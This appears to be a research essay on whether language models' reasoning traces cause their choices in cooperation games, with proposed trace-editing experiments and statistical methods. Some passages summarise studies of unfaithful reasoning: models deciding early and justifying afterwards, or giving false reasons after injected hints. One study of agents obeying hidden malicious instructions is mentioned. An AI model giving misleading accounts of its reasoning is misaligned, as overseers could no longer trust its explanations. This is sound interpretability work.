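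Statisticians call the trace a mediator if thinking changes the choice by way of the trace. To find out how much the words matter, a researcher can put different texts between the question and a forced answer. Let C(x) be the probability that the model cooperates after text x. Then:

**C(trace) − C(nothing)** = [C(filler) − C(nothing)] + [C(trace) − C(filler)]

Suppose a model contributes in 90% of runs when it answers immediately, 80% when it answers after meaningless filler, and 30% when it answers after its own reasoning traces. The extra computation then accounts for 10 points of the 60-point drop, and the content of the reasoning accounts for the other 50. This split is approximate because a model may compute less effectively over a row of dots than over real sentences.

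### Why counting reasons can't settle it

A model could choose at random and then write a reason that matches its choice 90% of the time. Cooperative reasons would then accompany 90% of its cooperative choices and 10% of its defections, a gap of 80 percentage points, even though the reasons had no effect on the choices.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* found a smaller gap. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the agents' stated reasons into 15 overlapping categories. When deciding how much to contribute, agents that became more cooperative during the game gave cooperative arguments 91.5% of the time, while agents that became less cooperative did so 28.1% of the time, a difference of 63.4 points. Arguments for free-riding appeared in 0.1% of the first group's decisions and 28.3% of the second's.

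The four ordinary models made up the cooperating group, and o1-mini was the only model in the defecting group. Any difference between o1-mini and the others could therefore have affected both the reasons and the contributions.

GPT-4o also classified only the short justification in each reply, not o1-mini's thinking trace, which OpenAI does not show to users. o1-mini may have made its choice in the hidden trace and written the justification afterwards. Some justifications open with the decision, such as one of Llama's that begins "Contributing 20 tokens in Round 6 seems like the best strategy". In those cases, the label given to the reasoning can partly reflect the choice itself.

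The link between reasons and behaviour was also weaker in other decisions. When choosing an institution, unstable agents gave social reasons about as often as cooperating agents did (86% and 85% of the time). Yet o1-preview, which the researchers class as unstable, chose the sanctioning institution less than half the time.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of models in repeated games, argues that such correlations show that reasons shape decisions. It calls the rationale "the pathway, not the echo", partly because the models' reasons changed predictably with the situation. But if a model chose first and justified its choice afterwards, its reasons would also change with the situation whenever its choices did.

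Counting words has similar problems. In *The Memory Curse*, several models mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their traces and still cooperated at high rates. In the tasks in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), models lose nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini rarely wrote about withholding help, but its groups still did badly because it made mistakes.

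### Changing the trace

Researchers can learn more by changing the trace and then forcing an answer. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation.

| Change to the trace | If the argument matters | If only the computation matters | If the model decided early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it off near the start | Choice often changes | Choice often changes | Choice stays the same |
| Replace it with filler of equal length | Choice often changes | Choice stays the same | Choice stays the same |
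| Swap in a trace that argues for the other option | Choice follows the new trace | Choice stays the same | Choice stays the same |

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts reasoning traces after every sentence and asks the model for a final answer, to find when the model becomes confident of the answer it eventually gives. The analysis excludes traces where the model was already right before reasoning. This makes sense for studying how reasoning helps, but a cooperation study that did the same would discard the best evidence that the model decides early.

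An unchanged answer after cutting sentences from the reasoning is also hard to interpret, because those sentences could still have mattered in the original run. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) points out that a model may work out the same answer again from the text that remains.

Editing a trace is more precise. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, a researcher could take a trace that correctly states that contributing loses the player 50 points, change "loses" to "gains", and delete everything after that sentence. If the model then contributed more often, the stated payoff would have influenced its choice. If it didn't, it may have noticed the mistake by checking the original rules.

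*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) removed steps from the traces of four reasoning models and estimated how much later steps depended on them. The first and last steps seemed to have special influence. In a cooperation game, the last step often announces the choice, so its influence would be little evidence that the argument drove that choice.

Swapping traces has the same problem, because a model might copy the conclusion and ignore the reasons for it. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) studied models that make navigation decisions, where a model given a fixed trace might copy a phrase such as "turn right". The study therefore also used traces that described the scene correctly but reached a wrong conclusion, and performance fell almost as much. In a cooperation game, an experimenter could delete the final recommendation and remove the option labels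 from the argument.

A trace written by the researcher can show that text can change a choice, but not that the model's own traces usually do. Traces from other runs of the same prompt are better for testing this. If a model cooperates in half of its runs, the researcher can insert traces from cooperative and defecting runs, with the conclusions removed, and check whether each new choice matches the choice in the run the trace came from.

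*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) gives most weight to experiments that hold the amount of computation fixed. It counts the visible text as mattering if changing a relevant step changes the answer and the same amount of computation without that content does not have the same effect. No cooperation study seems to have met this standard.

### A prisoner's dilemma interrupted after every sentence

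Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, came closest to answering this question. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on R1's output, play 250 prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds each, 50 against each of five fixed strategies. The model could see the previous ten rounds. They told it there was a 70% chance of another round and asked which action best served its long-run interest.

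After each sentence of a reasoning trace, the researchers closed the thinking block and measured the model's probabilities of answering "Cooperate" and "Defect". They published the probability of the best action against each partner, which the table converts into the probability of cooperating. The table leaves out a partner that defects forever after one defection, because the best action against it changes during the game.

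| Partner | Before any reasoning | After the whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 73% | 17% |
| Always defects | 66% | 6% |
| Chooses at random | 68% | 13% |
| Tit-for-tat | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning lowered the probability of cooperating by 36 to 59 percentage points. Both columns come from the same weights and the same game histories, so this is an effect on single decisions. This comparison avoids the problem in *The Memory Curse*, where players with and without reasoning responded to different histories.

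The model's first answers may not show a considered preference for cooperation, though. With an empty thinking block, it may have chosen the first option or the more agreeable word.

The fall in cooperation against tit-for-tat doesn't fit the idea that thinking moves models towards whatever the payoffs reward. With a 70% chance of another round, always cooperating with tit-for-tat earns 10 points on average, compared with about 7.3 for always defecting. The model often mistook tit-for-tat for a partner that always defects, especially after several rounds of mutual defection. In 94.6% of the rounds where it ended up misidentifying tit-for-tat, it had identified it correctly earlier in the trace.

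The model's choice settled at a median of 98% of the way through the trace. Its view of who it was playing settled earlier, at 29% for a partner that always defects and 88% for tit-for-tat. The 98% figure may exaggerate how late the model decided, because it marks the point where the probability stops moving away from its final value. A model could lean firmly towards defection well before then.

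These results are evidence against the choice being fixed before the trace begins, but they don't show whether it depends on the trace's argument or on the computation spent generating it, because cutting a trace removes both. The researchers also removed single sentences. In one round, removing a sentence about the partner's steady cooperation changed the model's predictions for later sentences. They measured the effect on the rest of the text but not how often the final choice changed, and they did not try replacing traces with filler or swapping them.

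The traces also left out some concepts. The researchers used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words it is inclined to produce. In 71% of rounds, words about punishment appeared in this readout but never in the trace. In one game against tit-for-tat, words about exploitation appeared in the readout 605 tokens before the trace mentioned the idea. Editing only the trace could therefore miss part of what influences the choice.

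### Do models decide before or during the trace?

Earlier work mostly used questions with correct answers. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested filler, cut reasoning short, and inserted mistakes. Tirapongprasert and colleagues cite it and 2025 work by Chen and colleagues as evidence that models settle on answers early and that the remaining text has little effect.

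More recent results are mixed. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied reasoning models deciding whether to call an external tool. A simple classifier could often predict the decision from the model's internal activity before the model wrote anything. The researchers then used a technique called steering to push that activity towards the opposite decision. This flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. The model often justified the new decision in its trace instead of resisting it.

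*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found similar signs of early decisions in ordinary models but not in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. That model's answers were harder to predict in advance on all but one set of questions, and steering almost never flipped them. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model to decide whether to intervene or stay silent, and tested it with thinking on and off. With thinking off, a classifier could predict the decision almost perfectly before the model replied, scoring 0.997 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. With thinking on, the classifier could predict the decision easily only near the end of the trace, where it scored 0.976.

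*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), which studied whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read, used a measure that would also suit cooperation games. The researchers ran each situation many times and calculated the share of variation in outcomes that came from differences between situations. This share is 1 if an agent always obeys in half of the situations and never in the others, and 0 if it obeys half the time in every situation. Turning thinking on lowered the share by 0.24 (interval 0.09 to 0.46), while changing only the sampling settings made almost no difference. More of the decision therefore depended on what happened during the reasoning.

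A one-shot public goods game might give a different result from a repeated one. The model has no history to review and no partner to identify, so it could settle on a choice much sooner than the model in the repeated prisoner's dilemma did.

Other experiments changed the text of the reasoning trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the thinking of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, with 100 samples for each of 50 questions. The hints changed the models' answers, but the models gave other reasons when explaining those answers. A model's own account of why it defected may be equally unreliable.

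*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) is closer to economic games because it studied choices about risks and losses. It steered models towards fear, either throughout the reply or only during the thinking. In several tasks the two approaches shifted choices by similar amounts, so much of the effect seems to have passed through the thinking. But steering changes the model's internal activity as well as its words, and the answer can draw on both.

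### Teaching Mistral to look ahead

*The Memory Curse* tried to change the style of a model's reasoning in a cooperation game through training. With 80 past rounds visible, forward-looking words such as "future" and "reputation" made up 50% of the counted terms in the combinations of model and game that stayed cooperative, and 34% in the others. The remaining terms were words such as "risk" and "betray". Since this was only a correlation, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on forward-looking traces to see whether it would cooperate more.

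The training data started as 12,000 traces that six models had written in the public goods game. Another model scored each trace for how forward-looking, coherent and specific it was. After further filtering, 1,843 traces remained, of which 1,751 went into training. The table shows cooperation rates with 80 rounds visible.

| Game | Before training | After training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
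| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% | +14.7 |
| Public goods | 50.3% | 99.9% | +49.6 |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% | +65.2 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% | +79.3 |

The researchers did not select traces by the action chosen, but 98% of the forward-looking traces ended in cooperation. The selection method made this imbalance likely, because the list of forward-looking terms included "mutual benefit" and variants of "maintain cooperation". Mistral, trained on these traces, could therefore have learned to cooperate without learning to look ahead. The researchers acknowledge that their design reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

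Their best reply is that the training carried over to the traveler's dilemma, where A3 was the cooperative option and A0 the least cooperative claim. A0 had been the cooperative option in the training game, so a model that had only learned to answer A0 would never have cooperated in the traveler's dilemma. However, Mistral could have learned a more general habit of choosing whatever is best for everyone, which would not require forward-looking reasoning.

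The other two games are weaker evidence of transfer. The paper states that the prisoner's dilemma used labels that never appeared in training, but the published prompt uses A0 for cooperation in both that game and the trust game. A habit of answering A0 would produce full cooperation in both. The same habit might also explain why 12% to 25% of traveler's dilemma runs collapsed into low claims when 5, 20 or 40 rounds were visible.

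Training must have changed how Mistral responded to similar histories, as well as giving the players a more cooperative history. Even with 78 invented cooperative rounds in its history, the original model cooperated in only 45% of trust game decisions and 52% of traveler's dilemma decisions.

The study has no comparison model trained on cooperative answers alone, or on cooperative traces that give other reasons, such as fairness. If either such model cooperated as much as the trained Mistral, forward-looking reasoning would not be necessary for the effect. Training on forward-looking traces that end in defection would be a better test, since the reasoning style would then favor cooperation while the trained action favored defection.

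Researchers could also insert the existing trained model's reasoning traces, without the final decisions, into the original Mistral. If the original then cooperated more, the text would be causing at least part of the effect. They could also make the trained model answer without reasoning. If it still cooperated more than the original did under the same condition, the training would have changed its choices directly. This test would work only in the trust game and the traveler's dilemma, because the original Mistral already cooperated in every decision of the other two games when it answered without reasoning.

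## How far does the answer depend on the game, the prompt and the sample?

When thinking lowers a model's cooperation, the model may have become less generous or may have worked out more accurately which action earns it more points. The prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game can't distinguish these explanations, because either one would lead the model to defect. The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the game and its wording, and most studies have used too few prompts to show how much the effect varies.

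### Selfishness or a better grasp of the payoffs?

A player may cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma out of generosity or because it misunderstands the game. Researchers can check understanding with a harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever its partner does. Selfish and generous players should both cooperate in it, so a model that defects has probably misread the payoffs or ignored them.

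| How thinking changes the model | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the harmony game |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes less generous | Falls | Stays the same |
| It follows its own payoffs more accurately | Falls | Rises, unless already at 100% |
| It defects more whatever the payoffs | Falls | Falls |

A model could also become less generous and more accurate at the same time.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, from October 2026, used this control. The researchers presented a 20-round prisoner's dilemma as an investment game, where choosing "project green" meant cooperating and "project blue" meant defecting. The models played scripted partners, and the researchers varied three things about them:

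- **Reputation.** The prompt described the partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown.
- **Strategy.** A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. An extortionate partner cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating while exploiting it.
- **Emotion.** After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face, with expressions that suited a cooperative partner, a competitive one or neither.

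This gave 18 combinations. The researchers then changed the payoffs to make a harmony game.

| Player's choice | Partner's choice | Points in the prisoner's dilemma | Points in the harmony game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | 5 | 8 |
| Green | Blue | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | Green | 7 | 7 |
| Blue | Blue | 3 | 3 |

In the harmony game, green earns 1 point more than blue if the partner chooses green, and 4 points more if the partner chooses blue.

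| | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 |
| Prisoner's dilemmas per combination | 39 | 10 |
| Harmony games per combination | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 43–57% | 52–57% |
| Cooperation in the harmony game | About 60% | 100% |

The ordinary models chose the dominant action only about 60% of the time. Their explanations suggest that they often copied their partner or misread the payoffs. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that blue would earn it at least 7 points, although it would earn only 3 if the partner also chose blue. The models mostly cooperated with generous partners, and the researchers attribute this to matching the partner's behaviour rather than understanding the game.

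The two groups contain different models from different generations, so any difference between them could explain the rise from 60% to 100%. The researchers also ran the reasoning models once per combination at their lowest effort settings, and all of them still cooperated throughout except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which defected in one game. The newer models therefore needed little thinking to find the dominant action, which suggests that their training explains more of the gap than the length of their thinking does. But the lowest setting may still allow some thinking, and the researchers say that the effect of thinking could only be isolated by switching it on and off in a model with fixed weights.

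Reasoning training does not guarantee success in the harmony game either. The researchers tested six open models, including Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking and a thinking version of Qwen3.5, and none cooperated fully.

Defecting in a repeated harmony game can make sense, because a player may accept a loss to put pressure on its partner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave this reason for defecting after its partner had chosen blue four times in a row, saying that a round in which both earned 3 points might persuade the partner to switch. A one-shot harmony game would rule out both copying and pressure.

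If ordinary models follow the payoffs this loosely, some of their cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may not come from generosity. A harmony game played with thinking on and off would help test this, but Li and Shirado, Affonso, and Tewolde and colleagues did not include one.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found other evidence that a reasoning model follows payoffs more closely. Twelve open models played an ultimatum game in which rejecting an offer earned the responder 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants the most points should reject offers below 40 and accept those above it. Only a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did so, and it was the only model with reasoning training. Two other models moved their acceptance thresholds part of the way towards 40, and two moved theirs in the wrong direction.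 However, the evidence comes from a single reasoning model, which completed only part of the experiment.

### One-shot and repeated play

The last round of a game with a known length is much like a one-shot game, because nobody can respond to what a player does in it. In the October 2026 study, the newer OpenAI model cooperated more or less than the older one depending on whether we look at the last round.

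| Cooperation rate | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds, all partners | 43% | 54% | 57% | 57% |
| Last round, generous partners | 72% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 11 percentage points more than GPT-4o overall. But in the last round with a generous partner, GPT-5.2 never cooperated, while GPT-4o did so in 252 of 351 games. The reasoning model might therefore have appeared much less cooperative than GPT-4o in a one-shot experiment and more cooperative in a long repeated game. The two Claude models show no such reversal.

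A non-reasoning model can also stop cooperating when no later rounds remain. In Affonso's ten-round games, GPT-4.1 cooperated 47% of the time in round nine and 1.5% in round ten. Cooperation also depends on how many earlier rounds a model can see, as the experiments on history length showed.

### Stated goals and surrounding stories

What a fall in cooperation means depends on whether the prompt states a goal. If the prompt tells a model to maximise its own points, as in the experiment by Tewolde and colleagues, and thinking makes it defect more often, the model has become better at its task. Without a stated goal, the fall may instead mean that the model gives less weight to other players' points.

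A prompt's moral language can conflict with the goal it gives the model. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) has two versions of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, and both tell the model to maximise its total points. One calls the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the other describes them as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. A model might respond mainly to the moral language when it answers directly, but give more weight to the goal when it thinks first. Thinking would then appear to have a larger effect under the moral wording.

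The story around a game can matter as much as the goal. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) embeds games in realistic scenarios. When the researchers added explicit payoffs to these scenarios, 14 models chose the equilibrium action 7.7 percentage points more often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, a game about who backs down first. They chose what was best for everyone combined 10.6 points less often.

In 490 prisoner's dilemmas presented only as payoffs, with no story, models defected 91% of the time on average. Thinking could therefore lower average cooperation in games like these by at most about 9 points.

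### Option labels and familiar games

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the wording of a prisoner's dilemma step by step, and the models answered without reasoning. The table shows the first player's cooperation rate when a model played a copy of itself.

| Wording | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named, equilibrium stated | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
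| Game named, equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Game not named | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Game not named, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Options called Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models always or nearly always cooperated when the actions were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", but only about half as often when the labels were neutral. In six randomly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, these models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

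Familiarity with the game had the opposite effect on Llama-3-8B. It almost always defected when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated about half the time when the prompt gave the same payoffs without the name. It may have learned that defecting is the textbook answer rather than deriving it from the payoffs.

These differences limit how large an effect of reasoning a study can find. With the game named and the options called Cooperate and Defect, chain-of-thought lowered the larger models' cooperation from 100% to at most about 22% on average. With Circle and Square, cooperation started at only 36% to 52%, so it could not have fallen by more than 36 to 52 points. Llama-3-8B already defected almost always in the named game, so reasoning had little room to lower its cooperation.

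The named prompt also stated that mutual defection is the equilibrium. Removing this statement barely changed the direct answers, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did not repeat the check with reasoning. A model that reasons step by step may use such a hint more than one that answers directly.

Bin Tareaf's design could help separate familiarity with an experiment from calculation. In a separate session, Bin Tareaf asks each model whether it can name the experiment from its instructions. The design also includes versions with a new cover story, with different numbers, and with payoffs that make the textbook result unprofitable. In the prisoner's dilemma, this last change makes cooperation the dominant strategy, turning it into a harmony game.

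Changes to a prompt that seem trivial usually have little effect, but the exceptions can be large. Bin Tareaf compared changes in how a prompt presented information, such as the order of the options, with changes in content, such as a moral framing. Behaviour shifted in 8 of the 71 comparisons that changed presentation and 56 of the 111 that changed content. But in one model, swapping the order of two actions lowered cooperation by 58 points.

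*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a study of a game in which players try to match or avoid each other's choices, uses every letter equally often as the label for each action and in each position. A preference for a letter or a position therefore cancels out of the averages, and the researchers can measure it separately.

The scale of a game's payoffs can reverse an instruction's effect on cooperation. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all of a game's payoffs by the same factor, which leaves the incentives unchanged. In most versions, telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that it was cooperative rather than selfish raised its cooperation by 16 to 28 percentage points. At the two smallest scales, where no payoff was above 1, the same instruction lowered cooperation by 21 and 23 points. An instruction to think might also have opposite effects at different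 scales.

### Floors and ceilings

Similar effects can look very different in percentage points when a model's cooperation rate starts near 0% or 100%. An alternative is to compare the odds of cooperation, meaning the number of runs in which a model cooperates divided by the number in which it defects. The odds ratio is the odds without reasoning divided by the odds with it. If cooperation falls from 99 to 93 runs out of 100, the odds ratio is (99/1) ÷ (93/7), or about 7.5. If it falls from 96 to 20, the odds ratio is (96/4) ÷ (20/80), or 96.

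The table applies both measures to three of Li and Shirado's results.

| Comparison and game | Cooperated, of 100 | Fall in points | Odds ratio | Rough 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on, public goods | 99 → 93 | 6 | 7.5 | 0.9 to 62 |
| GPT-4o and o1, public goods | 96 → 20 | 76 | 96 | 32 to 292 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, prisoner's dilemma | 3 → 0 | 3 | 7.2* | 0.4 to 141 |

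*After adding half a run to each count, because the odds ratio is otherwise infinite.

The fall in Claude's cooperation corresponds to an odds ratio of 7.5, which would be a large effect in a model that started at 50%, taking cooperation down to 12%. In Claude, the fall looks negligible next to the gap between GPT-4o and o1. In a model that started at 3%, the same odds ratio would take cooperation down to 0.4%, a change that a study with 100 runs could hardly detect.

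The odds ratio suits language models because, when a model picks directly between two options at temperature 1, the odds depend on the difference between the scores it gives them. A fixed change in that difference multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever the odds were before. Percentage points are still the better measure of practical consequences, because the number of contributions determines what a group earns.

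The change from 3 to 0 provides little information on either scale. The interval includes no effect, an effect like the one in Claude, and an effect larger than the difference between GPT-4o and o1. With 100 runs per model, a fall to zero is significant at the 5% level in Fisher's exact test only if the first model cooperates at least 6 times.

### What a hundred runs measure

Running one prompt 100 times gives a good estimate of how often a model cooperates under that prompt. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) treats two descriptions of a game as equivalent if they have the same actions and payoffs once the labels are matched, but it still estimates a separate set of choice probabilities for each description. More runs make each estimate more precise, but they don't show how the model would choose under other descriptions.

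Suppose the effect of thinking varies between equivalent prompts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. This is a guess, though the effect of the character instruction on Claude Haiku 4.5 varied by slightly more than that across payoff scales. If *J* is the number of prompts, *n* is the number of runs per prompt in each condition, and cooperation is near 50%, the standard error of the average effect in percentage points is:

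**√(15²/J + 5,000/(nJ))**

With one prompt and 100 runs in each condition, the standard error is 16.6 points. Increasing the runs to 10,000 lowers it only to 15.0. Spreading the original 100 runs over 20 prompts, with five runs each, lowers it to 7.8.

Decisions within a repeated game are not independent either. In Li and Shirado's mixed groups, for example, o1 became more cooperative as GPT-4o became less so. Each group is therefore closer to one observation than to many.

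By a standard formula, *N* decisions carry as much information as *N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where *m* is the number of decisions each group makes and ρ is the correlation between any two decisions in the same group. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, most models made 525 decisions, in five groups of 105. These would be worth about 46 independent decisions if the correlation were 0.1, and about 16 if it were 0.3.

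The perfect harmony scores in the October 2026 study are also less certain than they look, because each reasoning model's 360 choices came from only 18 games. If we count games instead of choices, 18 games without a defection are consistent with a model that defects at least once in up to 15% of games. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) avoids overcounting by comparing whole runs of a prisoner's dilemma instead of single rounds.

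### How many runs would a small effect need?

Suppose thinking lowers cooperation from 50% to 45% under a single prompt. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the number of independent runs needed in each condition is:

**(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560**

With 100 runs in each condition, an experiment has only an 11% chance of detecting a fall in cooperation from 50% to 45%. When cooperation starts near 50%, an experiment of that size can reliably detect falls of about 20 points. A fall from 95% to 90% takes fewer runs to detect reliably than an equal fall from 50%, about 430 in each condition, because rates near 100% vary less from sample to sample.

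Estimating the average effect across many prompts takes more. The table shows what a study would need to detect the same 5-point fall.

| How much the effect varies between prompts (standard deviation) | Runs per prompt in each condition | Prompts needed | Total runs in each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 20 | 86 | 1,720 |
| 15 points | 20 | 149 | 2,980 |
| 15 points | 100 | 87 | 8,700 |

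Researchers can generate the prompts from a few templates by varying the labels, option order, cover story and payoffs. But a model may respond similarly to prompts from the same template, so 149 close variants would provide less information than 149 separately written prompts.

A statistical model can then account for differences between games and prompts. With *T* equal to 1 when thinking is on and 0 when it is off, a suitable model is:

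**log-odds of cooperating = α + βT + a(game) + b(prompt) + [c(game) + d(prompt)] × T**

Here β is the effect of thinking in a typical game and prompt. The terms *a* and *b* allow cooperation to vary across games and prompts, and *c* and *d* allow the effect of thinking to vary across them. These four terms are random effects, meaning that the model treats the games and prompts as samples from a larger set. Repeated games need another term for each group of players.

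Leaving out the interactions *c* and *d* would make the estimate of β look too certain. Such interactions can be large. In the payoff-scaling results for six models, the effects of payoff scale and language that were common to all the models explained only 5.5% of the variation in cooperation. Differences in how each model responded to scale and language explained another 37%.

The model can't correct for a narrow choice of games. Three games are too few to estimate how much the effect of thinking varies between games, so a study with only three should report the effect for each one separately. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% are also a problem because their log-odds are infinite. Researchers can handle a few such rates by adding a mild assumption that extreme effects are unlikely, but if most prompts produce rates of 0% or 100%, the estimate will depend heavily on that assumption.
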